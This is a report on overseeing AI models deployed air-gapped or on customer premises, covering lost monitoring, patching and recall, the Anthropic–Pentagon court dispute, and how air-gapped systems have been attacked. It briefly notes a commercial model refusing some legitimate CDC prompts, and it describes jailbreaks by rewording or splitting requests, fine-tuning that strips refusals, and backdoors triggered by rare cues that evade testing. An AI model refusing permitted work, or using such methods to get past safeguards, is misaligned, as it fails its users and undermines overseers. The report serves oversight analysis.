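# Post-deployment oversight of AI models running air-gapped on customer hardware

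## What is an air-gapped AI deployment, and what does the developer lose by it?

An air-gapped AI deployment is an AI model running on computers with no connection to outside networks. Data gets in or out only on media that somebody carries, such as a disk, or through a controlled transfer point. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most secret systems this way, and some operators of power stations and factories do the same with the computers that run their machinery. Since 2025, these customers have been able to buy air-gapped versions of leading commercial language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

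Most users reach these models through a hosted deployment. They send requests to a data centre run by the developer or its cloud partner, and the model runs there and sends back replies, so the customer never holds a copy of it. The developer can see how people use the model, change it quickly, or turn it off. When the model runs air-gapped on the customer's hardware, the developer can do none of this directly, and any remaining oversight depends on the customer or on arrangements the two sides made before delivery.

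A model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who can copy the weights and run them has the model. Developers surround a model in use with a safety stack, which consists of classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable), filters, logging and human review. A deployed system also sends its developer telemetry, which is data about the system's use and behaviour. Telemetry can range from a count of requests and errors to the text of every conversation.

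Some safeguards are built into a model's weights, while others run separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes both kinds in its survey of its members' practices. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train a model to refuse harmful requests. Both measures shape the weights, so their effects are copied along with them. Classifiers that screen requests and replies, identity checks on users, and limits on what a model may do with other software are not part of the weights, so somebody has to install and run them again at an isolated site.

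This matters because, by the Forum's own account, the safeguards in the weights aren't strong enough alone. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of data) can undo its refusal training with only a few dozen harmful examples, and users can get past refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model may be reversible with modest effort. The Forum adds that developers currently rely more on measures they apply after deployment, because they can implement and assess those more reliably. An air gap weakens the developer's control over these measures.

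### Why customers want isolation

The oldest reason for air-gapping is secrecy. A defence ministry can't send classified documents to a commercial data centre over the internet, whatever the contract promises. Google was aiming at this market from the start. The US government had already authorised its air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret missions when Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that Google would supply its Gemini models to customers' own sites.

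Other customers have rules about where data may be stored and who may handle it. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian energy company Petrobras and the Brazilian legal software firm Forlex among organisations that want Anthropic's Claude models on their premises. Forlex said on the AWS product page that Brazilian law firms have strict duties of confidentiality, so many need to keep client data in their own data centres. KBY Technologies, in *Claude On Premises* (2026), points out that British data protection law doesn't require data to stay in the country, but that many public bodies and regulated firms set stricter rules in their own policies and contracts.

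A rule about where data may be stored doesn't forbid a network connection, though. A bank can often satisfy its regulator with a machine in its own building that stays connected to the supplier. This is connected on-premises deployment, and much of what vendors sell as "sovereign" AI works this way.

Customers may also run a model locally so that it keeps working when their connection fails, as it may for days on a ship or at a remote plant. Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026) lists limited connectivity as a reason, alongside sensitive data and the wish for operational control. Keeping the model working through an outage is a weaker requirement than having no connection at all.

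Some customers also fear that a supplier, or the supplier's government, will cut them off or demand their data. Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, links Microsoft's new support for disconnected sites to this concern. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, grants that Microsoft's on-site products help a customer keep operating, but finds that they leave its exposure to American law unresolved. An air gap would settle only part of the problem. Nobody can switch off a machine remotely without a network connection to it, but the customer still depends on the supplier for new versions, licences and replacement parts, and a government can block the export of all three.

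### What a developer does after release

Suppose a hosted model has been on sale for a month when a user finds a prompt that makes it write working attack code, which its training should have prevented. To respond, the developer relies on four functions, each of which needs a different connection.

The developer has to notice problems through *monitoring*. Classifiers screen requests and replies, the system keeps logs, and reviewers look into what the classifiers flag. One odd request may mean nothing, but the same odd preamble from thirty accounts in two days is a pattern. To find such patterns, the developer needs a steady and prompt flow of data out of the system, with enough of the text to judge it. A classifier can run behind an air gap, but comparing activity across customers is harder there because an isolated site has only its own traffic.

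The next step is *patching*, which may start with a new filter rule or a retrained classifier and later involve retraining the model itself. In a hosted service, engineers change one system and every customer has the fix at the next request. When the model runs on customer hardware, they need a way to get the fix into each site, whether it is a small file for a filter rule or a very large one for new weights. The exposure window is the time between a fix becoming available and its running at a given site. It can be close to zero for a hosted model, but for an air-gapped one it lasts until somebody carries the fix in, tests it and agrees to install it.

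If no fix works, the developer may want a *recall*, which means taking a released model out of use by withdrawing, disabling or replacing it. A developer that hosts its model can stop serving it, because the developer or its partner controls every copy. To recall a copy on someone else's machine, the developer has to get an instruction to the site, a person or system there has to carry it out, and the developer needs confirmation that this has happened. Without confirmation, the developer doesn't know whether the faulty model is still running.

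The last function is *learning from incidents*. Staff reconstruct what happened, add the case to their tests and use it in training the next model. This requires more detail than monitoring does, but a disk or written account is still useful if it arrives a month later. The technical demands are therefore light. The difficulty is that the record of an incident may consist of the text that the customer built the gap to protect.

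To monitor a model and learn from its use, the developer needs information from the customer's site. Patching the model requires sending something in, and recalling it requires both. Inbound data may carry malicious software and outbound data may carry secrets, so a customer who worries mainly about secrecy will accept a disk from the supplier more readily than hand one back. This suggests that the developer is more likely to get updates to an isolated model than to find out what it has been doing.

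### Four arrangements compared

The table shows what the developer can do in each common arrangement. "Closed" weights are ones the developer doesn't publish, and "open" weights are ones anyone can download under a licence.

| Arrangement | Monitoring use | Patching | Recall | Learning from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Developer or cloud partner can screen traffic as it passes, within its privacy terms | One change reaches every customer | Developer stops serving the model | Logs and user reports are at hand |
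| Connected on-premises | The link makes it possible; contract or hardware may hide all content | Supplier can install over the link | Supplier can withdraw the model over the link | Service data, plus what the customer reports |
| Air-gapped, closed weights | Only the customer can watch, with whatever tools came with the model | Someone carries the fix in and the customer accepts it | Developer asks the customer, or relies on a limit built in before delivery | Only what the customer agrees to release |
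| Downloadable open weights | None by the developer, unless the user chooses to send data | Developer publishes a new version that nobody has to take | Impossible for copies already downloaded | Public reports and outside research |

A customer can run an open-weight model behind an air gap, since open weights concern who may hold the model file and an air gap concerns whether the machine is connected to outside networks. Many customers do this because they need nobody's permission. The developer of a closed model keeps at least a contract, a known list of customers, and perhaps some hardware protection, such as confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area of the processor so that the machine's operator can't read its contents.

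The entry for connected sites also needs a caution, because the supplier may have promised not to use the connection to monitor the customer. In the AWS AI Factories, where Amazon's cloud division runs machines inside a customer's data centre, Amazon states that the companies whose models it offers have no access to customer content. Even a developer that hosts its own model may no longer be able to see how customers use it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a service that OpenAI began piloting with a few customers in November 2026. Prompts and replies stay encrypted while sealed hardware processes them, and OpenAI can't read either. OpenAI can still change or withdraw a model it hosts this way, but it has given up much of its ability to monitor use. A developer can therefore lose some of the four functions and keep others, and an air gap is unusual in impairing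 all four at once.

### Whose machines and whose staff

Vendors use the word "isolated" loosely. AWS, on its security blog, calls its AI Factories "physically isolated", but each one connects to a parent Region (a cluster of Amazon's public data centres), and the customer's administrators manage it through that Region's ordinary console. As Business Quarter explains in *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), the model's computation stays on site, but the service as a whole depends on Amazon's cloud.

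The location of the hardware is also a poor guide to who controls it. The AI Factory runs in the customer's building on the customer's power supply, but only AWS staff may operate it. In an isolated government region, which is nearly the reverse, a cloud company builds data centres for a government's secret work, cuts them off from the internet, and staffs them with its own cleared employees. These employees work behind the gap with the customer's data, know the equipment, and can install an update or read an alarm. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a cloud of this type. The model's developer may still be outside the gap, with the cloud company between it and the user.

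Oversight is harder when the customer owns and runs the machine. Customers can buy the NVIDIA computers for on-site Gemini from Google or through their usual dealers, as Shirodkar explains, and the product scales from one server to hundreds of racks. If the customer also supplies the administrators, no employee of the cloud company or the developer needs to be present. Oversight therefore depends more on whether the supplier has staff on site than on who owns the building.

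Some government use of AI is outside this report's subject because the model is hosted on the government's terms and users reach it over a network. One example is the custom ChatGPT described in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which runs on a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users.

### The market at the end of 2026

Information about which models customers can run on-premises goes out of date quickly. In spring 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Gemini would be the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told TechTarget that, until then, companies avoiding the cloud had only open models such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek.

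Google was the first to offer a closed model behind an air gap as a general product. *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) dates the general availability of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro to 27 August 2025, when the connected version was still in preview. Early customers included three Singapore government technology bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. Google gave customers audit logs and tools for detecting harmful content, so parts of the safety stack run behind the air gap, but their output stays with the customer. According to *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026), the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped platform by 30 October 2026. The platform also supports open models, including Google's Gemma and those of the French developer Mistral. In November, Google said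 it would bring Gemini to Cloud Dedicated, its product for sovereign clouds in Europe (Fraga, 2026, *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*).

Open-weight models give the customer more control. On 30 June 2026 the data software company Palantir introduced a system that runs the Nemotron models of the chip maker NVIDIA on isolated government machines. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that American agencies can train these models on their own data, keep refining them with feedback from live operations, and own the resulting weights. After a year of such training, an agency has a model that NVIDIA has never tested, and NVIDIA's fixes for the original Nemotron may not work on it.

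Mistral also sells through partners such as Cloudera, which makes software for storing and analysing company data. According to Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Goes Air-Gapped via Cloudera Mistral Deal*, their agreement of 10 September 2026 covers Mistral's full range of models and includes support for fully air-gapped sites. Blake also claims that air-gapped deployment is becoming a standard clause in regulated companies' contracts, but gives no figures, so it would be unwise to rely on that claim.

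At the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering models inside customers' own data centres through the AWS AI Factories. This was a first for Claude, and AWS lists OpenAI's models on the same terms. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that the Claude range covers Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in a limited number of regions. Wheatley describes Akbank as already a user, but Amazon says only that the bank is among those "looking to bring" Claude on site, which is the safer reading. Amazon says one reason Anthropic agreed was its new Nitro v7 hardware, which bars Amazon's own operators from customers' workloads. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, adds a commercial motive, which is that companies increasingly run open models on their own hardware and a closed model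 could not otherwise be deployed there.

This is connected on-premises deployment, with Amazon's staff in charge of the equipment, so it does not put Claude or OpenAI's closed models behind an air gap on a customer's own machines. Much about its oversight is still unclear from public information. KBY Technologies advises buyers to ask which logs and telemetry leave the premises, how new versions of Claude arrive, and who decides when to retire an old one. These questions concern three of the four functions, and none of the answers are in the launch announcement. OpenAI has also released the gpt-oss models with downloadable weights, which customers can run offline without asking for permission.

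Microsoft's Foundry Local lets customers run models offline on their own hardware. It was still a preview available by request in September 2026, and became generally available on 17 November for both connected and disconnected sites. Customers can use models from Microsoft's catalogue or supply their own, and when they test a model the scores stay on the local machines, according to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* (2026). Guardrails, Microsoft's word for the filters around a model, are a preview feature. The customer chooses which model does the filtering, whereas a developer hosting the model would select, tune and monitor the filter itself.

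In the same release, Microsoft (2026) previewed a way to turn a connected site into a disconnected one. The virtual machines and applications keep running and the stored data stays in place while control passes from Microsoft's cloud to the customer's own management system. A developer that agreed to supply a model because the site was connected could later lose that connection while the model keeps running.

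## What has the dispute over Claude in Pentagon networks shown about control after delivery?

Anthropic has supplied Claude to US military networks it can't access, and a lawsuit has made public how little control it kept over the model. In March 2026 the company sued the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, for excluding it from military work. The Department argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. In response, Anthropic had to explain in court what a developer can still do to a model after delivering it.

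### How the dispute began

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users and supplies through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Relations were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

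That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept the Department's terms, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

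Hegseth relied on two statutes that different courts review, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Department on 25 September.

### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which gives prompts a risk score and records it, but can't block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. The scores could still help somebody on the government's side of the air gap, but Judge Lin doesn't say who, if anyone, reads them.

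This left Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. The Department's version was already looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Judge Lin describes the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The company estimated that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It had accepted that risk to defend two bans, though it couldn't have detected a breach of either.

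Anthropic also doesn't control changes to a model in use. It supplies each model to the Department or to a main contractor, and its part in the deployment ends there. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can fix it only by training a replacement. Before a new model goes into service, the Department and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback. The Department then decides whether and when to install the model.

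Anthropic also can't shut down a deployed model. When the government wanted to remove Claude, its own staff had to do it. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the civil service, blocked access immediately, and Claude was unavailable at the Treasury by the end of the following week. The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove it. Air-gapping may explain little of this longer timeline, since contractors had built Claude into military products and needed time to replace it.

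Two episodes show how Anthropic heard about problems. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. In the second, more damaging episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's news article *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

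The government did not point to any step Anthropic had taken to stop that use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, still cited the question as a reason for distrust. A developer that receives no telemetry has to learn about its model by asking people, and in this case asking helped turn the customer against the supplier.

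### How reliable this account is

Most of these technical facts come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector at Anthropic, which has a strong interest in the answer. When Judge Lin calls his evidence undisputed or unrebutted, she means the government offered nothing to contradict it, not that an independent engineer had inspected the systems. She used the declaration as background on the technology and said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

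But the government was well placed to contradict Ramasamy. It had the deployed models in its own systems, and Michael had said that the Department was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. Evidence of a back door would have greatly strengthened the government's case, but it reported none. Its lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the Department's testing. So Anthropic very likely had no live control over Claude in these systems.

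The declaration is weaker evidence that the tests work well, because Ramasamy was describing a procedure that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. A deployed model is static, as he stated, only in the sense that its weights stay the same. It still needs monitoring, because users can give it new kinds of task or connect it to new software, and it may then behave in ways that nobody saw in testing.

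### From a live shut-off to a poisoned update

The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war if it believed the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or back doors. He didn't explain how Anthropic would reach a model inside the Department's systems.

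Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. They wrote that whether the company had real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

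Judge Lin treated the change as one of several signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. Another was an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that Hegseth had acted to punish the company for publicly criticising the government.

The later argument is still technically stronger, whatever the motive behind it. A supplier with no connection to a site can't interfere with the model running there, but it decides what goes into the next version. The Department guards against this by testing each version and controlling when to install it. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. They might still miss one, because a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only on a rare cue, and prompts that imitate ordinary work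 might never include that cue.

This problem applies to every supplier of large AI models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so only the government's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart. Judge Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could also try to hide an unwanted function in an update.

The D.C. Circuit's judges were more receptive to the concern about future versions. At the hearing on 19 May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the real-time "kill switch" and said the Department would still be worried about an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Even without sabotage, Anthropic might openly train its next model to refuse tasks that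 the current one performs, and a commander who relied on the model for those tasks would lose that capability.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The statute in the California case, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed it out of concern about attacks through a globalised technology industry. Judge Lin held that it deals with covert acts and hacks, not with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and had failed to consider less intrusive measures, which the statute requires. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

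The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under this Act. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, they read the Act to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why.

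Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a military customer has to keep taking new models, so whoever trains them keeps some power over what the customer can do.

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. The two courts disagreed about free speech, since the D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Their rulings on control after delivery conflict less than the outcomes suggest. Judge Lin was right that the Department can reject any particular version of Claude, but as the majority pointed out, it can't keep rejecting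 every new version without falling behind. A customer can avoid this dependence on the supplier by never updating, but it then keeps every fault in the old model.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's reason for banning Claude outright, which was that a narrower measure would have required a slow and expensive inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's main contractors. This suggests that the Department itself had no ready list of where the model was running. A developer trying to recall a faulty model from the same networks would need such a list and would have even less information for compiling it.

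Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her dissent, she argued that the Act requires intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct, because the words around "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, it doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

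Her warning matters for oversight because a developer that can't monitor its model depends on openly agreed limits. If the majority's reading stands, a developer could be excluded for insisting on such limits. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, disagrees. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

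The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the majority has given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, although Judge Lin has set aside the one under section 3252.

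### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Department was breaking with Anthropic. Control after delivery works differently under that agreement. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety stack around them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved in the work.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement preserves much of the control that Anthropic lacked. A developer that runs the classifiers can block a request as well as score it, and can change a filter without waiting for the customer to install a new model. Its cleared staff may be able to examine an incident inside the secure network, even if they can't share the details with colleagues who lack clearance. The cloud-only rule also keeps the model off computers aboard vehicles and weapons, where OpenAI would have no safety stack to operate.

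In an internal memorandum of 27 February, which the technology news site The Information later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about it. OpenAI had just won the business that Amodei's company was losing. Judge Lin mentions the memorandum in her order but made no finding on whether he was right, and OpenAI wasn't a party to the case.

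Apart from Amodei's opinion, there are reasons to doubt how much a safety stack can do here. A classifier may recognise a request to search a set of phone records, but the text alone may not show whose records they are or what legal authority the analyst has. The classifier may also be unable to determine whether a person will review a list of targets before anyone fires. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask, if the Department allows them to. Hegseth also instructed his officials in January to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. If OpenAI's filters blocked something the Department considered lawful, the two could have the same argument that Anthropic had with the Department.

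The public evidence about Anthropic is also stronger than the evidence about OpenAI. Anthropic's lack of access has been tested in litigation against an opponent with strong reason to disprove it. OpenAI's safety stack has had no comparable public test, so its agreement is better evidence of what a developer can negotiate than of how well the safeguards work. The agreement does show that secrecy alone need not exclude a developer from a classified network, since the customer can let it operate part of the system there.

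### How these networks differ from customer-owned hardware

OpenAI's approach would be hard to copy on a machine the customer owns and runs. It depends on a cloud where the developer can run its own software, and on cleared employees who can work with the customer. A company with one disconnected server in a factory is unlikely to pay for a resident OpenAI engineer, and OpenAI could not run the filters remotely without a connection.

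Anthropic's position with Claude Gov is closer to the customer-owned case, since it also hands over a model it can then no longer monitor. But several other organisations stand between Anthropic and the Pentagon's users. Cloud companies host Claude and test new versions, contractors build it into their products, and the Department has its own evaluators. A bank or water company that installs a model on its own hardware may have only a few administrators, none of whom has evaluated an AI model. The developer loses the same powers in both cases, but the Pentagon is much better equipped to take over the oversight.

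Customer-owned systems can still have better monitoring tools than Claude Gov, as Google's air-gapped Gemini does. Those tools help only if the customer assigns someone to read the output and gives that person authority to act on it.

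## How much protection does isolation give?

Customers accept weaker oversight of a model because they expect an air gap to keep attackers out. It mostly stops attackers who work over the internet, because it removes the connection they would use to put software in, steer it while watching the results, and take data out. But people still bring files across the gap on removable media, and an attack that needs no steering can come in with them.

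The table applies this to six kinds of attack on a deployed model. A backdoor (fifth row) is a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers.

| Route of attack | What an air gap does | What makes the attack harder to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion over a network | Blocks it, as long as no connection exists | Outside security firms get no data from the site |
| Theft of the weights | Blocks copying over a network, but not onto a disk | The developer has to rely on the customer's checks |
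| A tampered update | Hinders it: the customer has time to test, and the attacker can't steer planted code | Warnings from other customers arrive late |
| Hostile instructions in imported documents | Lets them in, but limits where the model can send data | The developer can't compare the text with attacks elsewhere |
| A backdoor trained in before delivery | Leaves it untouched | The developer never sees the model misbehave |
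| Insiders | Leaves them untouched | Only the customer's own logs and staff can catch them |

Nobody has published a record of attacks on air-gapped language models, so the best evidence comes from older isolated systems, especially industrial ones.

### How Stuxnet reached isolated machines

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It targeted the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter explains that this equipment was air-gapped, so the attackers needed an insider to carry the code in.

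Later versions of Stuxnet started further from their target. The worm logged the computers it infected, and Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used logs from recovered samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Virus Bulletin (2014) reports that, according to these logs, every infection began outside the Natanz plant, contrary to early news stories that the worm had escaped from it. Symantec's researchers suggested, in a scenario they labelled speculation, that a contractor or insider then took the worm inside, perhaps unknowingly, and that removable drives finally carried it to computers with no outside connection.

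The attackers couldn't count on reaching the worm once it was inside, so they built in everything it needed for the sabotage. Stuxnet looked for a specific set of Siemens controllers and other equipment, and did no damage where it didn't find them. At Natanz, by Zetter's account, the first version recorded normal readings for 30 days. It then closed valves on some centrifuges for up to two hours while feeding the recording to the engineers' screens. If the engineers inspected the controllers' code, Stuxnet removed its own lines before the code appeared.

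This went on from late 2007 until 2010. During that time, the engineers at Natanz saw false readings, and nobody outside the plant could inspect its systems. Stuxnet was discovered only after the attackers released a new version with too many ways to spread, which reached computers far from Natanz.

Symantec lost track of infected machines in a similar way. It had been counting them by monitoring their connections to the attackers' servers, and on 22 August 2010 new reports from Iran stopped. Symantec thought Iran had probably blocked the outgoing connections. That would have cut off the attackers but also ended the count there while computers were still infected.

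### Malware built for isolated networks

Stuxnet had an unusual purpose, but it travelled in a common way. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious software then known to have been built for air-gapped networks. All of them attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. All were designed for some form of spying, though at least one also carried out sabotage. About half could only bring data out, so the attackers couldn't send new commands once the software was inside.

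Researchers regularly demonstrate ways to get data out of an isolated computer through covert physical signals, but ESET found no confirmed case of their use in a real attack. A site with a limited budget should therefore control its USB drives before it considers shielding the room. It should also keep its computers up to date, because more than three-quarters of the 17 malware frameworks ESET studied relied on malicious shortcut or autorun files, and Microsoft had patched over ten critical flaws in shortcut handling within a decade. Isolated machines tend to get these patches late.

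Attackers can use a USB drive to move data and programs between an isolated computer and a connected one. ESET's later report, *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), describes a spying group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government body in the European Union between 2022 and 2024. The embassy attack began when somebody plugged an infected drive into an isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder. The malware stored details of that computer on the drive. When the drive was plugged back into a connected PC, the malware sent those details to the attackers and downloaded new programs to the drive, which ran the next time somebody used it on the isolated side.

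ESET never found out how GoldenJackal first got into either organisation. Attackers still use removable media to cross air gaps. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group that passed commands and data on removable media in a campaign discovered in December 2025.

A disk that carries updates to the model and returns its logs to the developer for oversight makes the same round trip that GoldenJackal exploited. Using separate media for each direction would make such an attack harder.

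Seventeen is a small number for 15 years of attacks, and ESET attributes all of them to advanced, well-resourced groups. Breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, so an air gap appears to deter ordinary criminals. But the count includes only attacks that somebody discovered. ESET finds new malware largely through telemetry from its customers' computers, and isolated machines don't send any. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

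### Isolated plants that turned out to be connected

Some supposedly air-gapped systems are connected to other networks. Industrial control systems once ran without any outside connection, but their owners later linked many of them to office networks or the internet for convenience or to meet reporting rules. In 2013 Zetter wrote about a researcher whose automated scan found 30,000 systems that anyone could open remotely without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York.

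More recent figures come from Dragos, a company that protects operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes. In 2025 it found poor separation between office and OT networks in 81% of its client reports and internet-facing systems in 53%, according to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. These clients aren't a random sample, and Dragos sells protection against these problems. The figures also can't provide a failure rate for air gaps, because they don't show how many of the owners believed their plants were isolated.

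Owners often lack the information to know how much protection isolation gives them. In a survey by the security training organisation SANS (2025), 31% of respondents had no central list of the points where people could connect remotely. Employees who need remote access and have no approved way to get it may also set up their own, according to SecurityWeek.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, is an example of misplaced confidence in isolation. The company told the Associated Press that its office and control networks were separate. Yet it shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline when ransomware hit its office computers in May 2021, and its chief executive later said this was because it feared the malware would spread to the control network. Zetter concludes that the company trusted the separation less than it claimed.

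A model on a factory server is only as isolated as the factory's network. The networks at these plants are probably much less well sealed than a classified military network, which has guards and regular inspections.

### Attacks that came through the supplier

A permanent connection to the supplier carries its own risk, because anyone who breaks into the supplier can reach all of its customers. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service did this by breaking into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many US agencies used to monitor their networks. The spies had entered the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the spies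 then chose a smaller group of valuable targets, including federal agencies. The breach began to come to light in November 2020, when the security firm FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems.

A customer with an air gap could have installed the same update from a disk. The spies would then have had code on the customer's network but no direct way to send it commands or retrieve the data it gathered.

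The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which was meant to destroy rather than spy, started with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found a backdoor in at least three of the program's updates from that year. The altered program checked M.E.Doc's official server for updates as usual, and the attackers used those exchanges to identify each company and send it commands. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* found that they had used stolen credentials to manipulate the server. Anyone watching the network would have seen what looked like a routine check with a trusted supplier.

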